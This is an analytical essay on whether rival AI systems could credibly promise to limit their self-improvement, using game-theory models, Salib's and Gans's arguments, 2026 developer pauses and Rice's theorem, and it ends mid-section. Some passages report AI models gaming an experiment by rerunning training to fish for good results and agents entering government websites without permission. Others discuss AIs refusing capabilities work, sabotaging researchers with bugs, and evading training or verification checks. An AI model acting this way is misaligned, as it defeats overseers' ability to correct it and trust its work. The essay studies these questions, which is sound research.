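# Could rival AI systems credibly commit to limiting their own self-improvement?

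## The race to self-improve and what a credible promise requires

An AI system self-improves when it makes itself more capable or builds a more capable successor. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is intellectual work. A machine better than people at all such work could therefore design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, as Salvaggio (2026) recounts in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

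Good considered a single machine. Competition among several adds a new problem, because each is pushed to improve quickly, and the fastest methods may also be the most likely to change a machine's goals. The rivals might all prefer to go slowly together, but it is an open question whether any of them could promise to do so and be believed by the others.

### Oesterheld's argument

Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher who works on game theory and AI, described this competition in *Self-improvement races*, a short essay posted on a personal blog in July 2016 (Oesterheld, 2016). The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a group that studies how to reduce suffering, published the same argument on its own blog under the same title.

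A system can improve itself by adopting only changes it can prove correct, or by trying changes and keeping those that seem to work. Every change with a proof also probably works, but many changes that probably work have no proof, so the cautious system has fewer options. Oesterheld concludes that a system willing to take risks can improve faster. Testing a program also tends to be easier than formally verifying it, and Rice's theorem rules out any general procedure for deciding which goals an arbitrary program pursues.

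Strictly, the comparison of sets shows only that a larger set makes the search no harder. How much faster the search goes depends on how many useful changes lie outside the provable ones, and the essay gives no estimate. For present systems, nearly all of them probably do, since nobody knows how to prove what a large neural network is aiming at.

The risk-taker could lose its own goals. Oesterheld compares the risk-taker to a charity that hires a director who has done well elsewhere. The charity may gain influence, but it may also change in ways its former leaders would dislike. For example, a director who is very good at raising money might move a charity for a neglected disease, year by year, towards whatever donors like best. The charity would grow but end up working for something else, though nobody had decided to abandon the patients. Value drift in an AI system is likewise an unintended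 change in the goals it pursues, caused by an improvement.

Small risks of drift accumulate. Suppose each improvement carries a 2% chance of drift, independently of the others. After ten improvements, the chance of at least one drift is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. After a hundred, it is about 87%. The 2% is invented, but with any fixed risk per improvement, the chance of at least one drift approaches 100% as improvements continue.

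A system with no rivals could avoid most of the risks of self-modification by taking its time. Competition makes that risky or impossible, because greater capability can give one side an advantage in a conflict, and a system that holds back while its rival does not may lose everything it cares about. Each system therefore has a reason to accept more risk for a better chance of winning. When they all do so, their advantages largely cancel but the risks remain, and Oesterheld thinks this can lead "with near certainty" to an outcome nobody intended. That outcome may benefit only the AI produced by a self-modification gone wrong.

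Oesterheld took the pattern from arms races between countries, and suspected that AI systems would handle it worse. Two human factions usually have similar values compared with those of a random AI, so each might rather see the other win than let an uncontrolled machine take over. An AI facing a rival with completely alien goals has less reason to hold back, because losing to the rival looks about as bad to it as losing its own goals through self-improvement. But AI systems may also communicate and negotiate better than people do, and Oesterheld doesn't settle which effect is stronger. The near certainty is a conjecture without a worked model behind it, and it depends heavily on a lead being very valuable. If the runner-up keeps most of what it values, coming first isn't worth a small chance of losing one's own goals.

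In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which no player would gain by changing only their own choice. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both would be better off if both cooperated. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag is best for each hunter if the other does the same, and hunting hares is best otherwise, so there is one equilibrium where both hunt the stag and another where both hunt hares.

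Rivals in a stag hunt need only reassurance that the others will keep a promise of restraint, but rivals in a prisoner's dilemma need something that changes the payoff from cheating. A self-improvement race could resemble either game, depending on the payoffs of restraint.

### What makes a promise credible

A promise is credible when others have good reason to believe its maker will keep it even when breaking it would benefit them. That reason is often a commitment device, which is anything that prevents the maker from breaking the promise or penalises them for doing so. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, gives the example of the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car can no longer swerve. If the other driver doesn't see this, it gives them no new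 reason to swerve and only makes a crash harder to avoid. Leskelä therefore defines the ability to commit as the ability to give others a picture of one's future behaviour that matches one's own.

Leskelä doubts that machines would excel at making credible promises, even though one program can in principle read another. Recent progress in AI owes more to training ever larger systems by reward than to any theory of how thinking works, so the resulting systems may be as hard to read as brains. People at least share an evolutionary history and have adaptations for dealing with one another. Two AI systems with different training may lack both, and could be worse than people at showing that they mean what they say.

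Leskelä also suggests that the weakness might be temporary. Systems that expect to gain from trust would have a reason to rebuild themselves to be easier for others to understand, so that their successors could make strong commitments. But a promise to limit self-improvement would have to hold during the period when the parties are least able to make one. The ability to commit can also do harm, because it makes threats more effective as well as agreements.

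To be worth believing, a promise to improve only by careful methods would have to meet several conditions.

1. It pays. Each party expects to do better, by its own values, under mutual restraint than in a race.
2. It has a definition. Careful improvement means improvement restricted to changes that pass an agreed check for value drift, and fast improvement means adopting any change that seems to work, without that check. The parties have to agree on the check.
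3. It is conditional. No party stays bound while its rival races. Where the parties are programs, one candidate is a program equilibrium, a set of programs, each able to read the others, that no player would gain by replacing alone.
4. Rivals can inspect it. Each has evidence that the system on display is the system actually running.
5. Rivals can monitor it. An inspection covers one moment, and improvement can resume the next day.
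6. Breaches do not pay, even allowing for the chance that nobody notices them.
7. It binds successors. A system that keeps its word and then builds another that is free to race has given its rivals nothing.

Human agreements face most of these conditions too. The last is harsher for AI, because the activity under restriction is the making of successors.

### How far AI already improves AI

Full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human help, had not happened by June 2026, according to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Parts of the process already run without people. The Decoder, which reported Anthropic's statement, also described how rival company OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague instruction. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research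 intern", which can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives March 2028 as the target for a full automated researcher. Also in September, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, as Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*.

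METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has made the closest outside assessment, for which its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The factor is 1.9 on Anthropic's composite of benchmark scores, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. The factor is 1.4 for models from all developers together. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives these details.

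Doubling the pace of AI progress implies a much larger speed-up in researchers' labour, which Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Capability grows with both computing power and better methods, so if the extra progress comes from methods alone, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, which is four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so Cotra's final guess is slightly higher, at about ten. The guess relies on a very simple model, but it is close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic staff informally report.

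Tests of AI working alone show much more modest results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5, each received 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training technique. The researchers compared the results with a technique that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 15% of the human technique's gain after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's achieved no real gain. Newer models that already knew of the human technique still did not fully match it.

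Both models also reran nearly identical training runs until chance made a useless method look good, and their records show that they understood what they were doing. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved states of the model in training). This bears on Oesterheld's distinction because fast improvement keeps whatever seems to work, and here the improver itself could make a useless method seem to work. The experiment concerned performance rather than values, but values are harder to measure.

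Other evidence points to judgment as the weak spot. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports case studies in which agents tackled the central questions of two unpublished papers and the papers' authors graded the output. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the researchers concluded that they can't yet do open-ended research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's latest survey of public models, asked models to design new evaluations. METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), although progress on tasks with checkable answers continued at an exponential pace. Inside OpenAI, agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, according to *AI agents ace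 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

These findings conflict less than they appear to. METR's study measured how fast Anthropic progresses when it uses its models, while Epoch AI measured how far a model gets on its own. Agents can greatly speed up a laboratory while people choose what to try and discard false successes. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects that division of labour to last. He argues that handing over tasks is a long way from recursive self-improvement, and the top level of Anthropic's own automation scale still stands at 0%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reaches the opposite conclusion from METR's report, which identified no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

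### Developers and states as stand-ins

OpenAI states that its people still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. A promise from one of its models would therefore not bind the company, which could retrain the model the following week. Today, only developers and the states that can regulate them or build their own systems can restrain self-improvement. Their attempts at mutual restraint are the closest thing to evidence about how AI systems might fare.

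Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers report how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and where the computing power goes. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This access matters because reviewers can honestly disagree with a developer's assessment. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

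Inspection also carries a risk, because the evidence that would prove restraint to a rival is much the same material that would help it race. Anthropic, for example, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers.

The comparison with AI parties is weak in several ways. Developers answer to courts and employ people who may refuse an order or talk to a journalist, while an AI system might have no equivalent. Their leaders also share most human values, a moderating influence that Oesterheld expected AI rivals to lack. But an AI system might one day be able to give a competitor a complete and readable copy of its own decision-making, which no company can do.

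A system whose goals drift while it improves itself may also no longer want what it wanted when it made the promise. This differs from a developer training a model that turns out to have the wrong goals, because the developer's own goals haven't changed. It can still regret the mistake, withdraw the model and go on honouring its agreements.

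## Deciding whether mutual restraint pays

Two rivals have a reason to agree on restraint if each does better when both hold back than when both race. But an agreement that nobody enforces will last only if neither can do better by racing while the other holds back. A small game with invented numbers shows when one condition can hold without the other.

### A worked example

Two equally capable systems each choose once between careful and fast improvement, and one ends up ahead. A system's payoff is 1 if it ends up ahead with its values intact, and 0.2 if its rival does, because a winner with intact values may leave the loser something. If the winner's values have drifted, both get 0.

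Careful improvement never causes drift in this game, and fast improvement preserves a system's values with probability q. When both use the same method, each wins half the time. A fast system beats a careful one 90% of the time. The expected payoffs are then:

- Both careful: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60 each.
- Both fast: the same sum, but it counts only when the winner's values survive, so 0.6q each.
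- Fast against a careful rival: 0.9 × q for winning intact, plus 0.1 × 0.2 for losing to a rival that is certainly intact, or 0.9q + 0.02.
- Careful against a fast rival: 0.1 × 1 for winning, plus 0.9 × q × 0.2 for losing to a rival that may be intact, or 0.1 + 0.18q.

Both systems prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race whenever fast methods carry any risk, because q is then below 1 and 0.60 exceeds 0.6q. Whether a system gains by cheating depends on q. If its rival is careful, it does better by staying careful when 0.60 exceeds 0.9q + 0.02, which holds for q below about 0.64. If its rival is fast, staying careful is better only when 0.1 + 0.18q exceeds 0.6q, which holds for q below about 0.24.

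Below 0.24, then, careful improvement dominates: it is the better choice whatever the rival does, and nobody needs a promise. Between 0.24 and 0.64 the game is a stag hunt, and above 0.64 it is a prisoner's dilemma. With q at 0.8, for example, the row system's payoffs are:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Careful** | 0.60 | 0.244 |
| **Fast** | 0.74 | 0.48 |

Each system gains 0.14 by switching to fast improvement if its rival is careful, and 0.236 if its rival isn't. So both switch, and each ends up with 0.48 instead of the 0.60 it would have had if both had stayed careful.

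Even in the stag hunt, a system needs some confidence that its rival will be careful. At q = 0.5, being careful is the better bet only if the chance that the rival is careful exceeds about 46%. At q = 0.6, that chance has to exceed 79%. An agreement that works by reassurance alone therefore needs stronger evidence as fast methods get safer, and above q = 0.64 no evidence is enough.

Research that makes fast improvement safer can therefore leave both systems worse off. At q = 0.5, two systems that trust each other stay careful and get 0.60 each. If the research raises q to 0.7, each system has a reason to cheat, so both race and get 0.42 each.

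The result also depends on the other numbers. If the rival's victory is worth 0 instead of 0.2, mutual restraint is worth 0.5 and cheating on it is worth 0.9q, so the dilemma starts earlier, at a q of about 0.56. If the rival's victory is worth as much as one's own, racing is worse than restraint at any q below 1. This fits Oesterheld's suspicion that AI systems with alien goals would race harder than human factions do. The advantage of speed matters even more. If fast methods beat careful ones only 60% of the time, careful improvement dominates up to a q of about 0.83, and the dilemma starts at about 0.87.

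Nobody knows q for any real system, and it depends on how long the race is. If each improvement carries the 2% risk of drift assumed earlier, q is about 0.82 after ten improvements, which makes the race a prisoner's dilemma. After fifty it is 0.36, which makes the race a stag hunt, and after a hundred it is 0.13, so low that neither system should race even if the other does. A system that looks only one improvement ahead would calculate q as 0.98 every time, and could end up in a long race that it would have refused if it had considered all the improvements together.

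### When caution is a matter of degree

Developers can usually become less careful by small degrees, which a model with only two options, careful and fast, leaves out. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets each competitor choose any level of safety. It models human teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but the mathematics would be the same for AI systems building successors.

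Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and picks a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winner's safety level. Otherwise, a disaster gives everyone 0. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 1 − e if a rival's does, where e is enmity. In the game above, a rival's victory is worth 0.2, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.8. The higher µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than on cutting corners.

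In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All of them choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more than letting a rival win. But the team also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The gain and loss are equal at s = µ/(en), and teams choose complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams or more enmity means less safety. With an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, two teams take every precaution, while five run a 60% risk of disaster.

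If every team knows every other team's capability, only the gap between the leader and the runner-up matters. To overtake, the runner-up would have to set its safety below the leader's by the full gap. That stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety has fallen to the gap divided by the enmity, so the leader lowers its safety to that level and no further. With an enmity of 1 and a gap of 0.1, the leader's safety is 0.1, and it wins with an AI that has a 90% chance of causing a disaster.

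In between, each team may know its own capability but not the others'. Strong teams can then afford to be careful, and weak ones gamble. For two teams, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster:

| | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
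| µ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, because teams have no special reason to gamble or cut corners when they don't know that they are behind or, if leading, how close their rival is. Full knowledge is usually the most dangerous when skill matters a lot. A team that knows only its own strength gambles if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which is rare. With full knowledge, a leader has reason to cut corners whenever the top two are close, which is much more common. The exception is the last row, where enmity and the return to skill are both low, and knowing everything is safer than knowing only one's own position.

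An inspection that proves a competitor is being careful will probably also reveal how far along it is, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a close competitor is a reason to take risks. But the teams in that model have no agreement with one another. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that coordination could move the teams off the equilibrium altogether, though they note that secrecy hinders the trust this would require. Inspection is therefore dangerous when it reveals a rival's strength without also securing a dependable limit on how the rival uses it.

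The model also fixes each team's safety level for the whole race. A commenter in the forum discussion *AI arms race* objects that a laboratory's leaders may become much more cautious once they believe their own work has become dangerous. Knowing one's own progress could then reduce the risk, even if knowing a rival's progress still increased it.

### Why an AI might hold back without any promise

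In these models, rivals want to improve quickly and need a reason to hold back. Two scholars have argued that a sufficiently capable AI would often already have one, because its improved successor could threaten it just as a powerful AI could threaten people.

The economist Gans (2018) modeled the argument formally in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*. He starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns everything on Earth into them. Gans puts this AI in a "jungle" economy, which has no trade and where a stronger agent can seize everything a weaker one owns. The AI starts with no strength but can spend resources to gain some. If extra strength always brings in more resources than the AI spends to gain it, the AI keeps adding strength until it is stronger than every human and owns everything.

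This result reverses if an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and if gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. This specialist would soon be stronger than the paperclip AI and would have different goals, so it would take the paperclip AI's resources and no paperclips would be made. The paperclip AI therefore never switches the specialist on. It would still switch on research AIs, because they gain no power and it can withhold resources from them. A research AI has the same reason not to create a power-seeker.

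In the numerical game this amounts to setting q at 0, where careful improvement dominates. The conclusion depends on two assumptions, and Gans tests both. Even if the paperclip AI built a specialist whose goal was to hand over whatever it seized, Gans thinks the specialist would keep accumulating power, because it could never be sure that its job was finished and switching itself off would be irreversible. If the AI could instead improve itself directly while committing its later self to the original goal, the takeover would return, and Gans says the paper can't settle whether this is possible. The model also starts with only one self-improving AI, so that AI has no rival to fall behind.

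Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, drops Gans's assumptions and argues more informally. Salib, a law professor, makes three claims:

1. An AI that can improve itself has reason to avoid creating a more capable system, itself in improved form included.
2. AIs that recognise this reason are much more likely to appear than AIs that don't.
3. If each AI prefers not to improve, they can resist improvement together.

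The opening claim rests on the premise that aligning a successor, which means getting it to pursue its maker's goals, is about as hard for an AI as for a person. Even if an AI copies the exact formula that scored its own training, its successor can learn a goal that merely resembles the intended one, because training rewards anything that goes along with a high score. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib cites, an AI learned to open chests with keys in a setting where keys were scarce. When moved to a setting with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for.

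Suppose an AI trained to make paperclips has come to value bending metal into shape. It trains a successor with the same scoring formula, and the successor discovers that casting paperclips is faster and comes to value casting. The successor scores better on the formula, but its maker would consider it a dangerous failure because it will divert metal from bending. The maker can't simply copy its own goal into the successor, because that goal is spread across billions of numerical parameters that nobody knows how to read.

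Salib considers three abilities an AI could develop: improving itself, seeing the risk in doing so, and aligning the improved version. The AI's behavior depends on which of the six possible orders these abilities appear in.

| Order of appearance | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves for a while, then pauses until it can align | Moderate |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves to the limit at once | High |
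| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, see risk, improve | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves to the limit as soon as it can | High |

Salib expects AI systems to gain easier abilities first. To see the risk, a system only has to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also has to do research at the frontier of machine learning. Alignment looks harder still, because there seem to be far more ways to build a capable AI than a capable and aligned one, so the search will turn up many unsafe improvements first. A system will therefore most likely see the risk, then become able to improve itself, and only then solve alignment. An AI that developed in this order would stop at roughly human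 ability until it had solved alignment, and people would have a chance to solve it first.

Some of the dangerous orderings of AI capabilities would also be less alarming if they were likely. If AIs could align their successors before they could improve themselves, alignment would have to be easier than people think, and they would probably solve it soon. Salib admits that this reassurance doesn't apply if AIs commonly improve themselves before they see the risk, and he rates the danger in that case as moderate or high.

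The forecast of a pause applies only "if AIs have their way", and so far they haven't. METR found an acceleration at Anthropic that is hard to reconcile with a general reluctance among capable models to help build their replacements, although people were directing the work. Salib explicitly excludes AI tools that people use to improve AI when the tools have no view of their own goals, and this exclusion may cover much of the current use of AI in AI development.

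A promise is relevant to the remaining claim, that AIs could resist together. Salib points out that AIs might be able to show each other their code or recognise that they are copies of one another, and that the first few systems able to improve themselves would be a small group. In a footnote, Salib suggests that AI development may be a stag hunt rather than a prisoner's dilemma, since everyone might be content not to build if nobody else did.

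A short post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, goes further and concludes that a misaligned AI which can't solve alignment would never make a significantly more powerful version of itself. This doesn't follow when the AI has rivals. Hard alignment makes fast improvement risky, which puts q below 1, but not necessarily below 0.24, the point at which a system in the numerical game would refuse to race whatever its rival did. With q at 0.8, a system that fully understands the danger will still race, because being left behind is worse.

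### Objections to the argument from fear

Critics doubt that self-improvement is as risky for an AI as Salib claims. One reason is that an AI's goals may be much simpler than human values, and so easier to preserve. Salib replies that even if the scoring formula is simple, the goals the system actually learned may not be. A commenter in the forum discussion of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* gives another reason, which is that an AI doing research could run and alter both itself and the process that trained it. Methods that have already produced this AI will plausibly produce others like it. The commenter therefore guesses that such a system could find ways to become far more capable without changing much in character.

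This seems a real advantage over a human developer, whose own mind didn't come out of the training process. Its size depends on how much a successor must differ to be better. Small steps with a backup at each stage would help catch visible changes, but would do less about unnoticed ones, because the altered system would have no reason to restore its earlier goals.

Some improvements, such as a faster processor running the same program, may hardly affect a system's goals. Salib accepts that this is a limited and low-risk form of self-improvement, but replies that it could require large physical projects, such as building a chip factory, which people would notice. Great speed might also change what a system does. A copy of a human brain running thousands of times faster would face such different opportunities that it might soon have little in common with the original person. A system that runs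 many copies of itself creates competitors if each copy's goal refers to that copy, as in "maximise the metal that I bend". It could limit that risk by giving the copies short tasks and deleting them afterwards.

Critics are probably right that an AI could gain a good deal, with little drift, from hardware and short-lived copies. That weakens Salib's prediction of a pause but strengthens the case for mutual restraint, because the more a system can gain by careful methods, the smaller the advantage of fast ones. In the numerical game, the dilemma shrinks to a narrow band at the top once fast methods win only 60% of the time. The same commenter expects that a leading system with a head start of only a few months could improve itself carefully and stay ahead. If other systems were serious contenders, it could seek a "self-improvement-only pact" with them.

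A harder problem is that the AI may not get to choose. Manheim, in *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, argues that current models that help with AI research are building their replacements, not improving themselves. The company will try to set the replacements' goals and will then discard the current models. Manheim argues that even an AI that cares nothing for people should refuse to take part, because it could lose from unchecked acceleration if the result is ruthless competition that no system controls. But Manheim concedes that the argument may change nothing, since a developer can punish refusal or train a new version until it stops refusing.

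One commenter in the forum discussion thinks refusals might be hard to train away, because a system could recognise training and behave differently once in use. Another expects AIs to reason exactly as companies do and conclude that if they refuse, a competitor's AI will do the work anyway. A participant in a tabletop exercise, where people play governments and AIs, reports that the misaligned AIs in one game refused to improve themselves because they didn't expect to control the result. This is rather weak evidence about AIs, since it shows that the argument can persuade the people playing them.

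Salib imagines AIs going beyond refusal and corrupting data or adding bugs to slow down human researchers. Even if that worked, it would be a poor basis for a promise, because a developer that discovered the sabotage would have good reason to replace the system, and the replacement would not have made the promise. As long as developers can overrule their models, the developers' own payoffs determine whether improvement continues.

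### Unilateral restraint in 2026

Developers made several attempts to hold back on their own in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold for longer. The company cited a security incident involving Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. It reported "great cost and delays", and its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

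Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, didn't follow. It said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), which also noted that neither company was stopping.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting the training of its most advanced models. It had disclosed that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without permission. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the company also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks but "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The pause ended on 1 October, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the stricter containment and monitoring the company now uses.

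These pauses look like what the commenter on the Armstrong model expected, with a developer becoming more careful after learning something alarming about its own systems. They also fit the low end of the numerical game, where fast methods look likely enough to go wrong that a developer does better by slowing down even if its rival carries on. Consistent with this, OpenAI resumed once it judged its safeguards good enough. The fit is loose because OpenAI was worried about break-ins and unauthorised actions, not about an AI changing its own goals.

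Anthropic followed in November, without an incident to prompt it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described the company's steps as voluntary and unilateral, and hoped they would start a "Race to the Top". He argues that responsible practices attract good staff, and that competitors then copy those practices to recruit. The main step was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym 2026) quotes him as calling this "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter there says Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety.

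Forecasters at the AI Futures Project saw less benefit in the delay. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that, according to their model, the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research during the first 14 days after training it. Lifland's group estimates that keeping this up throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability)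 by 37 days. Researchers lose little by waiting because they can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called the pledge hopelessly inadequate.

If the forecasters are right, the pretraining delay was a weak restraint that required little sacrifice. When a company falls only a few days behind, its rivals learn little about what it would do if restraint meant losing the lead. Amodei rules out going much further alone, arguing that a full stop is infeasible and would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

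In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns that every company and country faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. That pressure exists in both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma, since in either game a company loses out if it alone slows down. To know which game the companies are in, we would have to know what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals had slowed down, and none has yet been in that position.

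## Defining which improvements are allowed

Rivals that want mutual restraint have to agree on what it forbids. They could restrict the method of improvement, so that each system adopts only changes that pass a check for value drift, with no limit on how capable it becomes. Or they could limit capability itself, letting each system improve however it likes until it reaches an agreed level.

A rule on how systems may improve themselves directly addresses the risk that self-improvement will change a system's goals. A limit on the level of capability they may reach addresses the competition, since a system gains less by hurrying if it has to stop at the same point as its rival. However, a system could follow the agreed method and still gain a decisive lead, or stay below the agreed level after its goals had changed completely.

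### Why no check is perfect

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) describes a check on improvements in mathematical terms. A system p could replace itself with a candidate q. A check V takes both programs as input and must always return either 1 to accept the replacement or 0 to reject it. A score J measures how good each program really is, whether or not anyone can calculate it. The candidate is a true improvement if J(q) > J(p).

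The check is sound if it accepts only true improvements and complete if it accepts all of them.

Moser and colleagues write about improvement in general, but their result holds for any score J that depends only on what a program does, as long as some programs score higher than others. J could therefore measure how well a system serves the goals it had when it made its promise. A more capable successor that kept those goals would score higher than its maker, while one whose goals had changed would usually score lower.

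Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, already implies that no check can be both sound and complete. The theorem applies to questions about what a program does when it runs, such as whether it ever makes a paperclip, and not to questions about its text, such as how many lines it has. It states that no procedure can answer a question about behaviour correctly for every program, unless the answer is the same for all of them.

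This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a perfect detector of paperclip-makers. Given any program A, they could write a new program that runs A in isolation and makes paperclips once A has stopped. The new program is a paperclip-maker only if A stops, so the detector would reveal whether A stops. Since no procedure can do this for every A, the perfect detector can't exist.

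Moser and colleagues acknowledge that their result about checks nearly restates Rice's theorem. Their proof adds a specific candidate that defeats the check. They use a very simple score, which is 1 if a program stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose that V is sound and complete and always reaches an answer.
2. Let p be a program that outputs 0. It scores 0, so any program that scores 1 would be an improvement.
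3. Write a candidate q that runs V on the proposal to replace p with q. If V accepts, q outputs 0. If V rejects, q outputs 1.
4. If V accepts, then q scores 0. It is no improvement, so V isn't sound.
5. If V rejects, then q scores 1. It is an improvement, so V isn't complete.

A theorem by the logician Stephen Kleene guarantees that a program can refer to its own text, as programs that print their own source code do. The candidate is good exactly when the check rejects it. In an agreement about values, it would be a successor that works out whether it will pass the check and keeps its maker's goals only if it will fail.

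Real successors are unlikely to take this exact form, but anything that can predict a check can exploit it. Moser and colleagues list several ways to learn to predict one: asking the reviewer directly, observing which proposals it accepts, or reading its comments. The models in Epoch AI's experiment did something similar when they reran training until a useless method looked good, although they exploited chance rather than a paradox.

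Moser and colleagues show that several apparent fixes fail. One is to have the check flip coins, so that a candidate can't determine the verdict in advance. But if the check is right at least two-thirds of the time on every candidate, it could be run on all possible sequences of coin flips and the majority verdict taken. That would be a perfect check without any coins, which is impossible. A less demanding procedure, which only has to find one good proposal in a list, also fails. The list may contain only one serious proposal, and that proposal may be bad if the procedure picks it and good if it doesn't.

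Keeping the check secret helps because a particular candidate can't exploit a check it can't predict, although some possible candidates would still defeat it. But rivals have to agree on the check, so both will know it. One rival could keep a set of secret test questions for the other, but it could then fail its competitor at will. A neutral third party could hold the questions instead, if the rivals can find one they both trust.

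The theorem also doesn't cover a check that consults a person, because a person isn't a program of the kind it describes. Moser and colleagues take this as a reason to base decisions on something outside the automated loop. Consulting a person helps less when the AI systems are much more capable than that person, since they may find the person easier to predict than a program.

### What an imperfect check can guarantee

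Soundness and completeness are impossible only in combination. A check that rejects everything is sound, and one that accepts everything is complete.

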